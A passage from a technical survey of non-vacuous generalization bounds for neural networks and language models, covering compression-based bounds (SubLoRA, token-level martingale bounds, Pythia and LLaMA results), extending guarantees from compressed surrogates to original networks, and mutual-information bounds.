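With GPT-2's vocabulary and α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces this maximum to 0.015 bits but raises Δ to 22.2 bits. Lotfi and colleagues choose α after training from a list of eight values, which adds 3 bits to the description. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model.

### Whole documents as examples

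To get independent examples, Lotfi and colleagues count each document as one example, whose loss is its average loss per token. This average also lies in the interval of width Δ, and it doesn't matter how strongly the tokens within a document depend on one another. The code-length bound carries over with an extra factor of Δ:

population risk − empirical risk ≤ Δ √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

where m is the number of documents. The disadvantage is that m is small. OpenWebText, the collection of web pages they used, has about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, and a description with 4 bits for each would allow a gap of 87 bits per token.

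They therefore needed a far shorter description, so they trained the network from scratch in a form that allows one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) writes the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 4, this takes 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. Their method, SubLoRA, generates those numbers from a random subspace like the one used for image classifiers, which leaves between 5,000 and 200,000 numbers to describe. It rounds each of these to one of 11 or 17 levels. With 25,000 numbers and 11 levels, the description takes at most 86,500 bits, and the gap is about 1.2 bits per token.

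Lotfi and colleagues measured the training loss on 10,000 random documents, which took 45 minutes on one GPU. Measuring it on all 9 billion tokens would have taken three days on eight GPUs. They accounted for the sampling error by applying Hoeffding's inequality a second time, which adds about 0.2 bits to the bound.

| GPT-2 with 124 million weights | Bound (bits per token) | Validation loss (bits per token) |
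|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | – | 15.62 |

The SubLoRA bound was the first non-vacuous bound for language model pretraining, but the model it covers is very poor. On geometric average, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 20 for the ordinary model, and a sample of its text includes "The UK I The, are the on the the under". SubLoRA changes only the output layer and some matrices in the attention layers (which combine information from different positions in the text), and leaves everything else at its random starting values.

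Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better bounds and conclude that they are more compressible, but the evidence is weak. Four models with 354 to 849 million weights have bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits better than the smallest model, and the bounds do not improve consistently with size. The smallest model has a better bound than two of the four on the share of tokens for which the model's first choice is wrong. However, the search for good settings was much less thorough for the larger models, so their best achievable bounds may be lower than those reported.

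### Counting tokens instead of documents

A better bound needs a larger sample, which we can get by treating each token as a data point. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that allows dependence between tokens.

For a fixed model, let Z_i be its expected loss on token i, given all earlier tokens, minus its actual loss there. The expectation is over the tokens that the source of the text might have produced at that point. Z_i is zero on average whatever the earlier tokens were. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's total winnings over a series of fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results.

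The proof of Hoeffding's inequality used independence only to split the mean of a product into a product of means. For a martingale, one can instead bound the factors one at a time, starting from the last token. Given all the earlier tokens, the mean of the last factor is at most exp(λ²Δ²/8) for a loss of range Δ. The same bound then applies to each earlier factor in turn. This gives Azuma's inequality, which has the same form as Hoeffding's. The union bound over models works as before, so the formula for documents also holds for tokens, with m now the number of tokens.

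Because the sample grows from 8 million to 9 billion, a description can be about 1,100 times longer for the same gap. At 4 bits per weight, GPT-2's gap falls from 87 bits per token to 2.6. Much milder compression therefore becomes practical. Lotfi and colleagues tried LoRA in every linear layer, without a subspace. They also tried Kronecker products, which build a large matrix from scaled copies of a small one, and Monarch matrices, which are products of two block-diagonal matrices with a reordering in between. They also took models that others had trained in the usual way and compressed them only by rounding their weights. For LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, they used published versions with 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight and computed the bound on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

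| Model | Compression | Bound (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | SubLoRA | 10.49 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Kronecker products | 8.03 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | LoRA in every linear layer | 7.85 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Monarch matrices | 7.65 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Rounding only | 7.61 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | Rounding only | 8.50 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Rounding only | 10.47 |
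| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | 4.28 |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 2 bits per weight | 4.52 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | 6.14 |

Uniform guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary and 14.97 with LLaMA's. The paper's shorter table gives 6.39 for the 70-billion-parameter model, but that row seems to belong to the version tuned for chat. Rounding the weights of an ordinary GPT-2 worked as well as any of the special training methods, and the rounded model writes fluently. Its sample is a news item about omega-3 fatty acids that mentions a researcher at the "Duke Center for Bioethomics and Bioengineering".

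Within each family, the bound gets worse as the model grows, because the description gets longer while the data stay the same. With α = 0.1, two bits per weight add about 1.1 bits per token to the bound for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model. That difference is greater than the larger model's gain in accuracy.

A bound of 7.6 bits might reflect only common word pairs. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best Markov chain bound was 10.5 bits, with one token of context, and it rose to 22.4 with four tokens because the table of counts becomes so large. GPT-2 models limited to the same short contexts had bounds of 11.1 with one token and 7.9 with four, so GPT-2 stores these patterns far more compactly than a table does. But extending GPT-2's context from four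 tokens to 1,024 improved the bound by only 0.3 bits, so the bound provides little evidence about what GPT-2 does with longer passages.

### Accounting for how much the loss varies

Azuma's inequality allows for a loss that swings across its whole range at every token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, by Marc Finzi and colleagues, replaces it with an inequality that takes the actual variation into account, in the style of one that David Freedman proved in 1975. For a model with N weights, D training tokens and b bits per weight, the complexity is

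C = (N/D) · b · ln 2 + (1/D) · ln(|K|/δ).

The first part is the length of the description in nats per training token. The second pays for the confidence level and for tuning one number over a grid K of 1,000 values, and it is negligible when D is in the billions. With all losses in nats, the bound is

risk of the smoothed, quantised model ≤ training loss of the original model + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap.

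The term C ln V is the complexity, C, multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing, ln V. The earlier bound multiplied the range of the loss by √(C/2), which is much larger than C when C is small, and seven times as large when C = 0.01.

Σ, the loss variation, measures how far each token's loss is from its expected value. Finzi and colleagues calculate this expected value by averaging the loss over the model's own predictions for the next token, because the true distribution of text is unknown. Σ is at most twice the root-mean-square difference between the expected and actual loss, and the exact formula gives a value about a fifth of that limit.

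The term √(2C) is the smoothing cost. Smoothing adds at most about −ln(1 − α) to the average loss, and the worst loss of ln(V/α) enters the bound multiplied by C. The sum of the two is smallest when α is about C/(1 + C), where it equals

C ln V + (1 + C) ln(1 + C) − C ln C.

The last two terms together are at most √(2C). Since C is known in advance, this choice of α adds no bits to the description.

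The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. It falls as b rises, while C grows in proportion to b.

Finzi and colleagues give an example with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight. Twenty is roughly the "compute-optimal" ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. C is then 3 ln 2/20, or 0.104, which they round to 1/9. They set both Σ and the quantisation gap to 0.1. However, their measurements of Σ follow 0.27 + 8,337 · N^(−0.54), which gives 0.385 for a billion weights. The last column therefore repeats the calculation with that value and the unrounded C.

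| Term | With C = 1/9, Σ = 0.1 | With C = 0.104, Σ = 0.385 |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Loss variation, Σ√C | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Smoothing cost, √(2C) | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Quantisation gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Total (nats per token) | about 1.8 | about 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats per token, so the guarantee is about 3.8 nats per token, while a bound of nearly 11 would be vacuous. A loss of 3.8 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 45, and 2 nats to about 1 in 7. Simplifying the smoothing term to √(2C) adds about a tenth of a nat to the guarantee, because it gives 0.46 where the exact expression gives 0.34.

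A fourth bit per weight would add nearly half a nat, so it helps only if it reduces the quantisation gap by more than that. Increasing the data to 200 tokens per weight, with the same quantisation gap, would reduce the total considerably, to about 0.4 nats.

### The Pythia models at 4 bits

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers published the training data and many checkpoints from training, so Finzi and colleagues could pick, for each model, the checkpoint trained on about 20 tokens per weight. For the two smallest models, they interpolated between checkpoints. They rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method that adjusts the remaining weights after each rounding step, and set δ to 0.01.

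At 4 bits, C is 0.139 for every model. The C ln V term is about 1.5 nats and smoothing adds about 0.5, and neither changes with model size. The loss variation and quantisation terms contribute a fraction of a nat and shrink as the models grow. The training loss also falls, so the bound improves with scale.

Finzi and colleagues left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it "failed to quantize properly". They suspect its learning rate, since this was the only checkpoint taken from the end of training, when the rate had dropped. The theorem still holds for a badly rounded model, but this model's large quantisation gap would have loosened the bound and broken the trend. The theorem gives a separate guarantee for each model, and the improvement with size is only an observation about the Pythia models that GPTQ compressed well. To argue that C should fall with scale, Finzi and colleagues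 also estimate the information in the weights from the training curve, but that estimate is not a valid code length.

### Why new documents are not covered

The quantity on the left of both token-level bounds is not the population risk on new text. It is

(1/D) Σ E[loss on token k | the tokens before k],

where the sum runs over the D positions in the training data. Imagine going to each position, keeping everything before it, and letting the source of the text write the next token again. The bound limits the model's average loss on these redrawn tokens. The contexts are always the ones from training.

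A new document consists almost entirely of contexts that never occurred in training, and a model could in principle predict badly in these while doing well in the contexts it was trained on. Suppose a model stores a 30-bit fingerprint of the opening of each of OpenWebText's 8 million documents. It predicts normally when a document's opening matches a fingerprint and produces nonsense otherwise. The fingerprints add 240 million bits to the model's description, which is only 0.02 nats per training token, so the token-level guarantee barely changes. Yet the model would fail on more than 99% of new documents. The document-level bound excludes such a model, because 30 extra bits per document would make the bound vacuous. The token-level theorem does not exclude it, although there is no reason to think that ordinary training produces such a model.

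Lotfi and colleagues argue that the token-level quantity is still informative, because many different tokens can plausibly follow most contexts, and a model that had only memorised the training tokens would do badly on redrawn ones. This is a good reply to the objection that the bound only measures memorisation. They also estimated the quantity for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA 2 to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weaker evidence, because almost anything that improves with model size would correlate with accuracy across these four models. The bounds themselves get worse with size over the three GPT-2 models in the table above.

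In some applications, the contexts that matter are those in the training data. For example, biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and use a model to suggest which amino acids to change. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

Generated text is further from what the theorem covers. A model that writes a paragraph conditions on its own earlier output, so its contexts drift away from the training data. Average log loss is also a poor measure of whether an answer is correct, because one wrong token can spoil a calculation while hardly changing the average. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In addition, the guarantee is for the smoothed model. In their example α is about 0.09, so sampling from that model would produce a token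 chosen uniformly from the whole vocabulary about once every eleven tokens.

### Shorter descriptions and generated answers in 2026

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2025 bound but replaces rounding with a method that gives a much shorter description of the model. A teacher model trains on real text, while a student model trains only on its own proposed text. At each step the teacher selects one of the student's proposals and the code records which one, which takes few bits when the two models nearly agree. Anyone with the code and the random seed can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher. For compute-optimal models the description takes around one bit per weight, and fewer as models grow.

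The bounds are tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy. For a student with 247 million weights that predicts text one character at a time, the bound on the gap is 0.26 nats per character, or roughly one nat per token at about four characters per token. The bound applies to the student but not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues never produce the compressed file, because finding the right proposals would take time exponential in the number of bits per step. This doesn't weaken the bound, which only requires that a code of that length exists.

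A bound on generated answers is possible if each prompt counts as one example and the loss is whether the final answer is right. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) does this for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on problems with checkable answers. The prompts are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The model samples its answers at random, which can be done by adding random noise to its score for each token and picking the token with the highest noisy score. The noise does not depend on the weights, so it can be treated as part of the data, and the answer is then a fixed function of prompt, noise and weights.

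As with the pretrained image classifiers, the description only has to cover the change made by fine-tuning. This had already helped Lotfi and colleagues, whose error bound for recognising duplicate questions was 35% when they fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 and 72% when they started from random weights. Zhu and colleagues first train a large update by reinforcement learning, then train a tiny one to imitate it and round each of its numbers to one of five values. With between 440,000 and 2.5 million prompts per domain, they guarantee accuracy within 6 to 11 percentage points of the compressed model's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. These guarantees are 9 to 51 points above the original Qwen model's accuracy.

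These bounds concern correct answers to new prompts from the same distribution, which is what users of such a model care about. However, they depend on the prior being independent of the prompts. If Qwen's pretraining data included some of the same questions, the pretrained weights could already contain answers that the description length does not count. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public benchmarks such as MMLU, which is part of the general-knowledge set.

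## Extending the guarantee to the uncompressed model

Most of the guarantees so far cover a pruned, rounded, noisy or smoothed surrogate for the network, but people usually want to know about the original. The original's description is too long for a useful code-length bound, so any guarantee for it has to be derived from the surrogate's.

It is easy to check that the original network f and the surrogate g agree on the training set, but this does not extend g's guarantee to f. Suppose g is a 1,000-byte classifier that makes no errors on 60,000 training images of digits, so its population risk is at most 9%. Suppose f is a lookup table that stores those images with their labels and answers "zero" for every other image. Then f agrees with g on the whole training set but is wrong on about 90% of new images. A guarantee for f therefore requires some reason to believe that f and g also agree on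 new inputs.

### Three bounds with unknown constants

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, studied the difference f − g. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training inputs. A class that can match any pattern of signs can also fit noise. Applying this directly to f brings back the huge complexity of the full network. Suzuki and colleagues instead use a local version, which considers only differences whose root-mean-square size over the population is at most some r. If the original networks all lie close to their surrogates, these differences form a much smaller class. Up to constants, the gap of f is then at most

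r/√n + local complexity of the differences + complexity of the surrogates.

A bound for the surrogate g based on the training loss of the original model f has to add the full compression error, because g may fit the training data worse than f does. In the bound for f, this error is divided by √n, so the bound can be tighter than the one for g.

The theorem assumes bounded inputs and outputs, and a loss that changes no faster than the network's output. To get concrete rates, Suzuki and colleagues also assume that the weight matrices are close to low rank, which they checked in numerical experiments. The quantity inside the square root of the bound then grows linearly with the network's width, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

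Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, doubted that this approach "can avoid paying significantly for the high complexity of f". Their alternative starts from an inequality for classifiers that output a probability for each class:

error of f ≤ 2 E‖p_f(x) − p_g(x)‖₁ + 2 E[1 − p_g(y | x)].

The vectors p_f(x) and p_g(x) hold the class probabilities that the two networks assign to input x, and y is the correct label. The second term depends only on g, so a bound for simple networks applies to it. The first term involves no labels, so Hsu and colleagues estimate it on as many artificial inputs as they have the compute to generate. Using more of these inputs reduces the penalty for the complexity of f.

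This works only if the artificial inputs cover the real ones. The bound multiplies the measured distance between f and g by the largest ratio of the true input density to the artificial one. Hsu and colleagues analyse a method in which half of the artificial images are uniform noise and half are training images with Gaussian noise added. If the true density varies smoothly, the ratio approaches 4 as the training set grows.

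For images, however, it approaches 4 very slowly. The correction shrinks like n^(−α/(2α + d)), ignoring a logarithm, where d is the number of pixel values and α, at most 1, measures smoothness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so even with α = 1 and all 50,000 training images this factor is 0.996. The recipe also sets the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise to 0.996, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the theorem would require f and g to agree on images that are mostly noise.

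Hsu and colleagues trained a small residual network with a test error of 6.7% on CIFAR-10. They then used distillation to train copies that imitated it under a penalty on complexity, doubling the penalty each time. The copies' bounds fell from about 10^15 to about 10^5 while their outputs hardly changed, but a bound of 10^5 is still uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Their results for MNIST networks of widths 64, 256 and 1,024 are more informative. Before distillation, the networks' margins divided by the complexity measure differed with width, but afterwards they were nearly the same. Much of the extra complexity of the wider networks therefore had little effect on their predictions.

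*Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) places the requirement on the compression method. The method may use random numbers, as long as they don't depend on the training data. For any single input, in the training set or not, the compressed network's output must be close to the original's with probability at least 1 − 1/n over those random numbers. The random projections of Arora and colleagues meet this condition with almost no changes.

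The proof uses the compressed network g to bound the population error of the original network f. If f misclassifies a new example, g has at most a small margin there, except with probability 1/n. Since g comes from a small set of networks, a union bound shows that g has small margins about as often on new examples as on training examples. If g has a small margin on a training example, f has a fairly small one too, except with probability 1/n. The population error of f is therefore not much larger than the share of training examples on which f has a small margin.

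Arora and colleagues' cushions need extra care, because they are worst-case values over the training inputs. Grønlund and colleagues define them separately for each input and round the worst training values up to whole numbers. A union bound over the possible values then costs (2d + 1) log₂ n bits for d layers, or about 600 bits for 19 layers and 50,000 examples. For fully connected networks with d layers, they obtain

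population error of f ≤ margin loss of f + O(Δ + √(margin loss × Δ)),

where Δ is roughly the size of the compressed description divided by n. If no training example has a small margin, the last term disappears and the gap is of order Δ, while Arora and colleagues had √Δ for the compressed network. This is an improvement only when Δ is below 1.

None of these three results gives a usable numerical bound. Bazinet and colleagues point out that the bounds of Suzuki and Hsu depend on universal constants that cannot be computed. Grønlund and colleagues also leave their constant inside the O(·), but their compression algorithm is explicit enough to estimate the size of the compressed network. For a network with two layers of weights, 100 hidden units and 60,000 training examples, the algorithm keeps at least four million numbers per layer, even with the best possible margins and cushions, which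 makes the bound vacuous.

### Counting disagreements on unlabelled data

Bazinet and colleagues replace these assumptions with a measurement. They set aside m unlabelled inputs that play no part in training f or g, and count how often the two networks predict different labels. If f is wrong on an example, then either g is wrong too, or g is right and the two disagree. Averaging over the population gives

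population risk of f ≤ population risk of g + probability that f and g disagree.

The last term doesn't involve labels. If f and g disagree on k of the m inputs, k behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is the largest probability of heads, p, for which the probability of k or fewer heads is at least δ. When k is zero, the limit is the solution of (1 − p)^m = δ. For 10,800 inputs and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.04% with no disagreements and 1.0% with 84 disagreements (0.78% of the inputs).

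Adding this limit to a code-length bound for g gives a guarantee for f that fails with probability at most 2δ. Every constant is explicit, and no term depends on the complexity of f, so f can be any size and trained in any way, including on the same labelled data as g. The only new requirement is a set of unlabelled inputs from the same distribution, which need not be large. In an MNIST experiment, the bound varied a lot with fewer than 1,000 inputs and improved little beyond one or two thousand.

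The inequality is loose when f is more accurate than g, because it adds every disagreement to the bound on f's risk, even where f is right and g is wrong. The rate at which the two networks disagree is at least the difference between their error rates, so the right-hand side is at least 2 × (risk of g) − (risk of f), however many inputs are available. The guarantee can therefore be tight only if g is almost as accurate as f.

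One way to get such a surrogate is to train g to imitate f on the unlabelled inputs themselves. The disagreement count is then too optimistic, for the same reason that training error is. The remedy is another union bound, which gives g the share δ · 2^(−L(g)) of the failure probability in the disagreement term as well. With Hoeffding's inequality for both terms, the result is

population risk of f ≤ empirical risk of g + √((L(g) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) + observed disagreement + √((L(g) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

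The code length now appears in the bound twice, once in the term for the labelled examples and once in the term for the unlabelled ones. For the 84 disagreements in 10,800 inputs and a surrogate of 320 bits (40 bytes), this raises the limit on disagreement from 1.0% to about 4%, even with a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's. Unless unlabelled data are plentiful, imitation is worthwhile only if it reduces the disagreement by more than this increase.

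### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network for MNIST (0.50% test error) and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 (5.84% test error). The unlabelled sets had 10,800 and 9,000 images respectively, and the surrogates were not trained on them. The table shows two kinds of surrogate: networks compressed with SubLoRA, and networks with random weights and a PAC-Bayes bound. All bounds hold with 99% confidence.

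| Surrogate | Data set | Test error of surrogate | Bound for surrogate | Added for disagreement | Bound for original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% | 1.00 points | 3.45% |
| Compressed | CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 14.91 points | 35.06% |
| Random weights | MNIST | 0.82% | 2.28% | 2.55 points | 4.83% |
| Random weights | CIFAR-10 | 11.33% | 14.04% | 14.09 points | 28.13% |

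Extending the bound from the surrogate to the original adds one percentage point on MNIST and about 15 on CIFAR-10. The increase on CIFAR-10 is largely because the surrogate is much less accurate than the original, with a test error of 14.95% compared with 5.84%. At these error rates, no amount of data could bring the bound for the original below about 24%.

Bazinet and colleagues first trained each surrogate in the ordinary way on part of the training set, 20% for MNIST and 50% for CIFAR-10. As with the earlier data-dependent priors, the compressed size, about 40 bytes for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, covers only an adjustment to that network, and the bound uses only the remaining examples.

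Bazinet and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the bound favoured small adjustments, which improved the pretrained network marginally "if at all". Their search started at 100 adjustable numbers and did not include leaving the network unchanged. About 18,000 labelled images remained after pretraining. If the pretrained network misclassified 15% of them, a plain test bound would put its error at no more than 15.6%, compared with a bound of 20.15% for the adjusted network. The random-weight surrogate for CIFAR-10 also learned little after pretraining, with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from its prior.

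The random-coreset baseline leaves out the adjustment. It trains a network with the original's architecture on a random subset of the training data and tests it on the rest. Since the subset does not depend on the images' content, the bound needs no code length. This baseline gave the tightest bounds for the original networks, 1.79% on MNIST and 17.36% on CIFAR-10.

Bazinet and colleagues got much worse bounds when they chose the subset using three methods designed to select informative examples. The best of these bounds were 21.50% and 81.72%. The bound must then account for the information needed to identify the chosen examples. If a method keeps a tenth of the data set, this takes 0.47 bits per example in the whole set. Pick-To-Learn, a selection method with a sharper bound of its own, gave 3.90% and 57.13%.

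The best guarantees here therefore come from held-out labels, without compression. The surrogate is still useful because it lets the original train on all the labelled data. The surrogate is tested on labels the original has already used, and only the unlabelled images must be new to both models.

### Imitating and rounding text classifiers

Imitation is more practical when unlabelled data are abundant. Bazinet and colleagues used it to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with about 500,000 labelled reviews and some 2.8 million others treated as unlabelled. The original models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller language model. They trained each surrogate by starting from publicly available pretrained weights and learning a SubLoRA adjustment of about 2 KB, using the true labels for the first set and the original model's predictions for the second.

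The second code-length term is small at this scale. Two kilobytes is about 11,400 nats, or 0.004 nats per unlabelled review, compared with 0.023 per labelled review.

These experiments measure error with the Huber loss, which grows with the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer and here cannot exceed 0.18. The disagreement argument extends to any loss that changes by at most K times the change in the predicted probabilities. The bound multiplies the measured distance between the two models' outputs by K, so it is useful only if K is small. K is 0.2 for the Huber loss, but for log loss with ten classes and the smoothing that Bazinet and colleagues use, it is 10,000, which makes the bound vacuous. Their alternative for log loss requires labelled examples that the original model has not seen, and those examples could be used to test the original model directly.

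| Original model | Test loss of original | Test loss of surrogate | Bound for surrogate | Bound for original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.152 |

The GPT-2 bound is worse than guessing, since a model that always gives each class a probability of one half has a Huber loss of 0.08. Bazinet and colleagues call both bounds non-vacuous because they are below 0.18. The GPT-2 surrogate imitated the original model poorly. GPT-2 is about twice the size of DistilBERT, yet the search selected an adjustment of the same size, because a longer one would have increased both terms of the bound too much. The bounds on the error rate of both original models are below 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

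Disagreement counts can also be used to compare two models when neither has a useful bound. The difference between their population risks is at most their disagreement rate, so a company can check that a rounded model is nearly as accurate as the one it replaces. Bazinet and colleagues rounded the weights of the same two text classifiers to 2, 4 and 8 bits. Rounding to 2 bits did serious damage, and the tightest bounds came from 8 bits. At 4 bits the limit on disagreement was about 2%, so a 4-bit model's error rate is within about two percentage points of the original's. GPT-2 reached this limit only when training took the rounding into account. The comparison does not establish how accurate either version is, because the 4-bit models are far too large for a code-length bound.

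### Bounds that need no surrogate

A bound computed directly from the original network would avoid the problem of disagreement. Bounds based on the size of the weights apply to unmodified networks, but when Bazinet and colleagues computed a recent one, it was about 3 × 10^8 for their MNIST network and 4 × 10^21 for their CIFAR-10 network.

The bound of Than and Phan, which uses the number of training images n_i in each region of the input space, is far smaller. It is the training error plus a term that depends on the number of regions (200 in their experiments), the confidence level and the counts n_i, mainly through the sum of (n_i/n)². This added term does not depend on the network, so it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 ImageNet networks when the regions are built around random points in pixel space. When the regions are found by clustering the validation images, the vision transformer's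 bound of 30% consists of an added term of 26.5 points and a training error of 3.5%.

The formula uses the same term for every network, so it cannot be right for all of them. A lookup table could store every ImageNet training image with its label and output "goldfish" for all other images. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would put its population error at no more than 36.65%, but it would get about 99.9% of new photographs wrong. Than and Phan's theorem allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, so it covers this table and is false as stated.

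The proof makes a mistake when it holds the trained network fixed and then treats the training images in each region as independent draws. This is correct only for a network chosen before the data arrive. The other bounds account for a trained network's dependence on the data with a union bound or new data, but this proof uses neither. The figures for the 30 networks are therefore not valid guarantees, although the true error rates are probably below them.

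Bazinet and colleagues raised a different objection, that Than and Phan had chosen the regions by clustering the training images, which their theorem does not allow. When Bazinet and colleagues clustered the unlabelled images instead, the error bounds were 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the 90% error of random guessing. In their revised paper, Than and Phan choose the regions without using the training images, but this does not fix the proof.

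Their own measurements also show that the added term contributes little. Across networks, the computed bound has a correlation of 0.79 with test error, the same as training error alone. They report a correlation of 0.986 for a weighted sum of the network's error rates in the different regions. But they calculate those error rates from labelled validation images, so the sum is a reweighted validation error and should track test error closely.

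## Bounding the gap by the information weights carry about the training data

A code length counts every bit of a model, including bits unrelated to the training data. If a learner ignores its data and returns a random 1,000-byte file, the file takes 8,000 bits to describe, yet the learner cannot have overfitted. The mutual information I(S;W) between the training set S and the weights W that training returns excludes such bits. It is zero for the random file and grows only as the weights come to depend on the examples.

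### The Xu–Raginsky bound

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, built on work by Daniel Russo and James Zou to bound the expected gap by I(S;W). Their theorem assumes that the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian. This means that, for any fixed weights and every λ,

ln E[exp(λ(loss − mean loss))] ≤ λ²σ²/2.

A normal distribution with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality, and any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies it with σ = 1/2.

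The proof compares two ways of pairing weights with a data set. In the real pairing, the weights come from training on S. In the decoupled pairing, they come from training on some other, independent data set, so S is a fresh test set for them. I(S;W) is the KL divergence from the real pairing to the decoupled one. A formula due to Donsker and Varadhan relates this divergence to averages. For any function F of the data and the weights,

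I(S;W) ≥ E_real[F] − ln E_decoupled[exp(F)].

Let F be λ times the gap, where the gap is the population risk of W minus its average loss on S. In the decoupled pairing the gap is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/(2n). This gives

I(S;W) ≥ λ E[gap] − λ²σ²/(2n).

The right-hand side is largest when λ = n E[gap]/σ², where it equals n E[gap]²/(2σ²). Rearranging,

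|E[gap]| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W)/n).

Xu and Raginsky apply the formula to the empirical risk instead of the gap. This leaves a small flaw in their proof, because the population risk also varies with the weights and adds to the spread. Subtracting the population risk first, as above, corrects the proof, so the theorem still holds.

For discrete weights, I(S;W) is at most the entropy of W, which is at most the expected code length of W. For a 1,000-byte model, that length is 5,545 nats. With n = 60,000 and σ = 1/2, the expected gap is therefore at most √(5,545/120,000), or 0.215, the same as the code-length bound.

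The KL divergence used in PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks, averaged over training sets, is also an upper bound on I(S;W). This average divergence from the posterior to a prior P equals I(S;W) plus the divergence from the overall distribution of W to P, so it equals I(S;W) only when P is that overall distribution, the best possible prior. If the run that Dziugaite and Roy reported is typical, the weights of their noisy MNIST network carry at most about 5,144 nats of information about its 55,000 training images.

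One can also design training to limit the information. The Gibbs algorithm draws weights w with probability proportional to P(w) exp(−β × empirical risk of w), where P is the prior. For a loss between 0 and 1, its expected gap is at most β/(2n), regardless of the number of weights. With 60,000 examples and β = 6,000, this bound is 0.05. But a small β keeps the weights close to the prior, so they may fit the data badly. The guarantee on the population risk is the risk of any chosen model h, plus L(h) ln 2/β, plus β/(2n). The middle term is 0.04 for a 40-byte model but 0.92 for a 1,000-byte model, which makes the guarantee almost useless for the larger model.

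I(S;W) depends on the unknown distribution of the data and on every set of weights that training might have returned, whereas a code length is a property of one trained model. In practice one has to bound I(S;W), for instance by the file size, or estimate it, for instance from the training curve.

### Average gaps and single runs

The Xu–Raginsky bound concerns the average over many training sets, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. Ruling out cancellation is cheap: replacing I(S;W) with I(S;W) + ln 2 gives a bound on the average size of the gap. A guarantee for a single run costs far more. Xu and Raginsky show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

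|gap| ≤ √(8σ² (I(S;W)/δ + ln(2/δ))/n).

For the 1,000-byte model and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.92, which is vacuous. The code-length bound gives 0.215 at the same confidence.

Dividing by δ allows for learners that carry little information on average but have a large gap in some runs. For example, a learner might memorise its training set in a random 10% of runs and return a fixed model in the rest. Its average information is a tenth of what a full memoriser carries, but when it does memorise, the gap is as large as memorisation can make it, and a 95% guarantee has to cover those runs.

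Other measures of information are more sensitive to rare runs. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the weights can raise the chance of guessing some property of the training set. For the occasional memoriser it is only about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, below that of a full memoriser. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, give the corresponding bound:

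P(|gap| ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp(leakage − nη²/(2σ²)).

If the weights always fit in 8,000 bits, the leakage is at most 5,545 nats, and with 95% confidence the gap is again at most 0.215.

### Compressing weights after training

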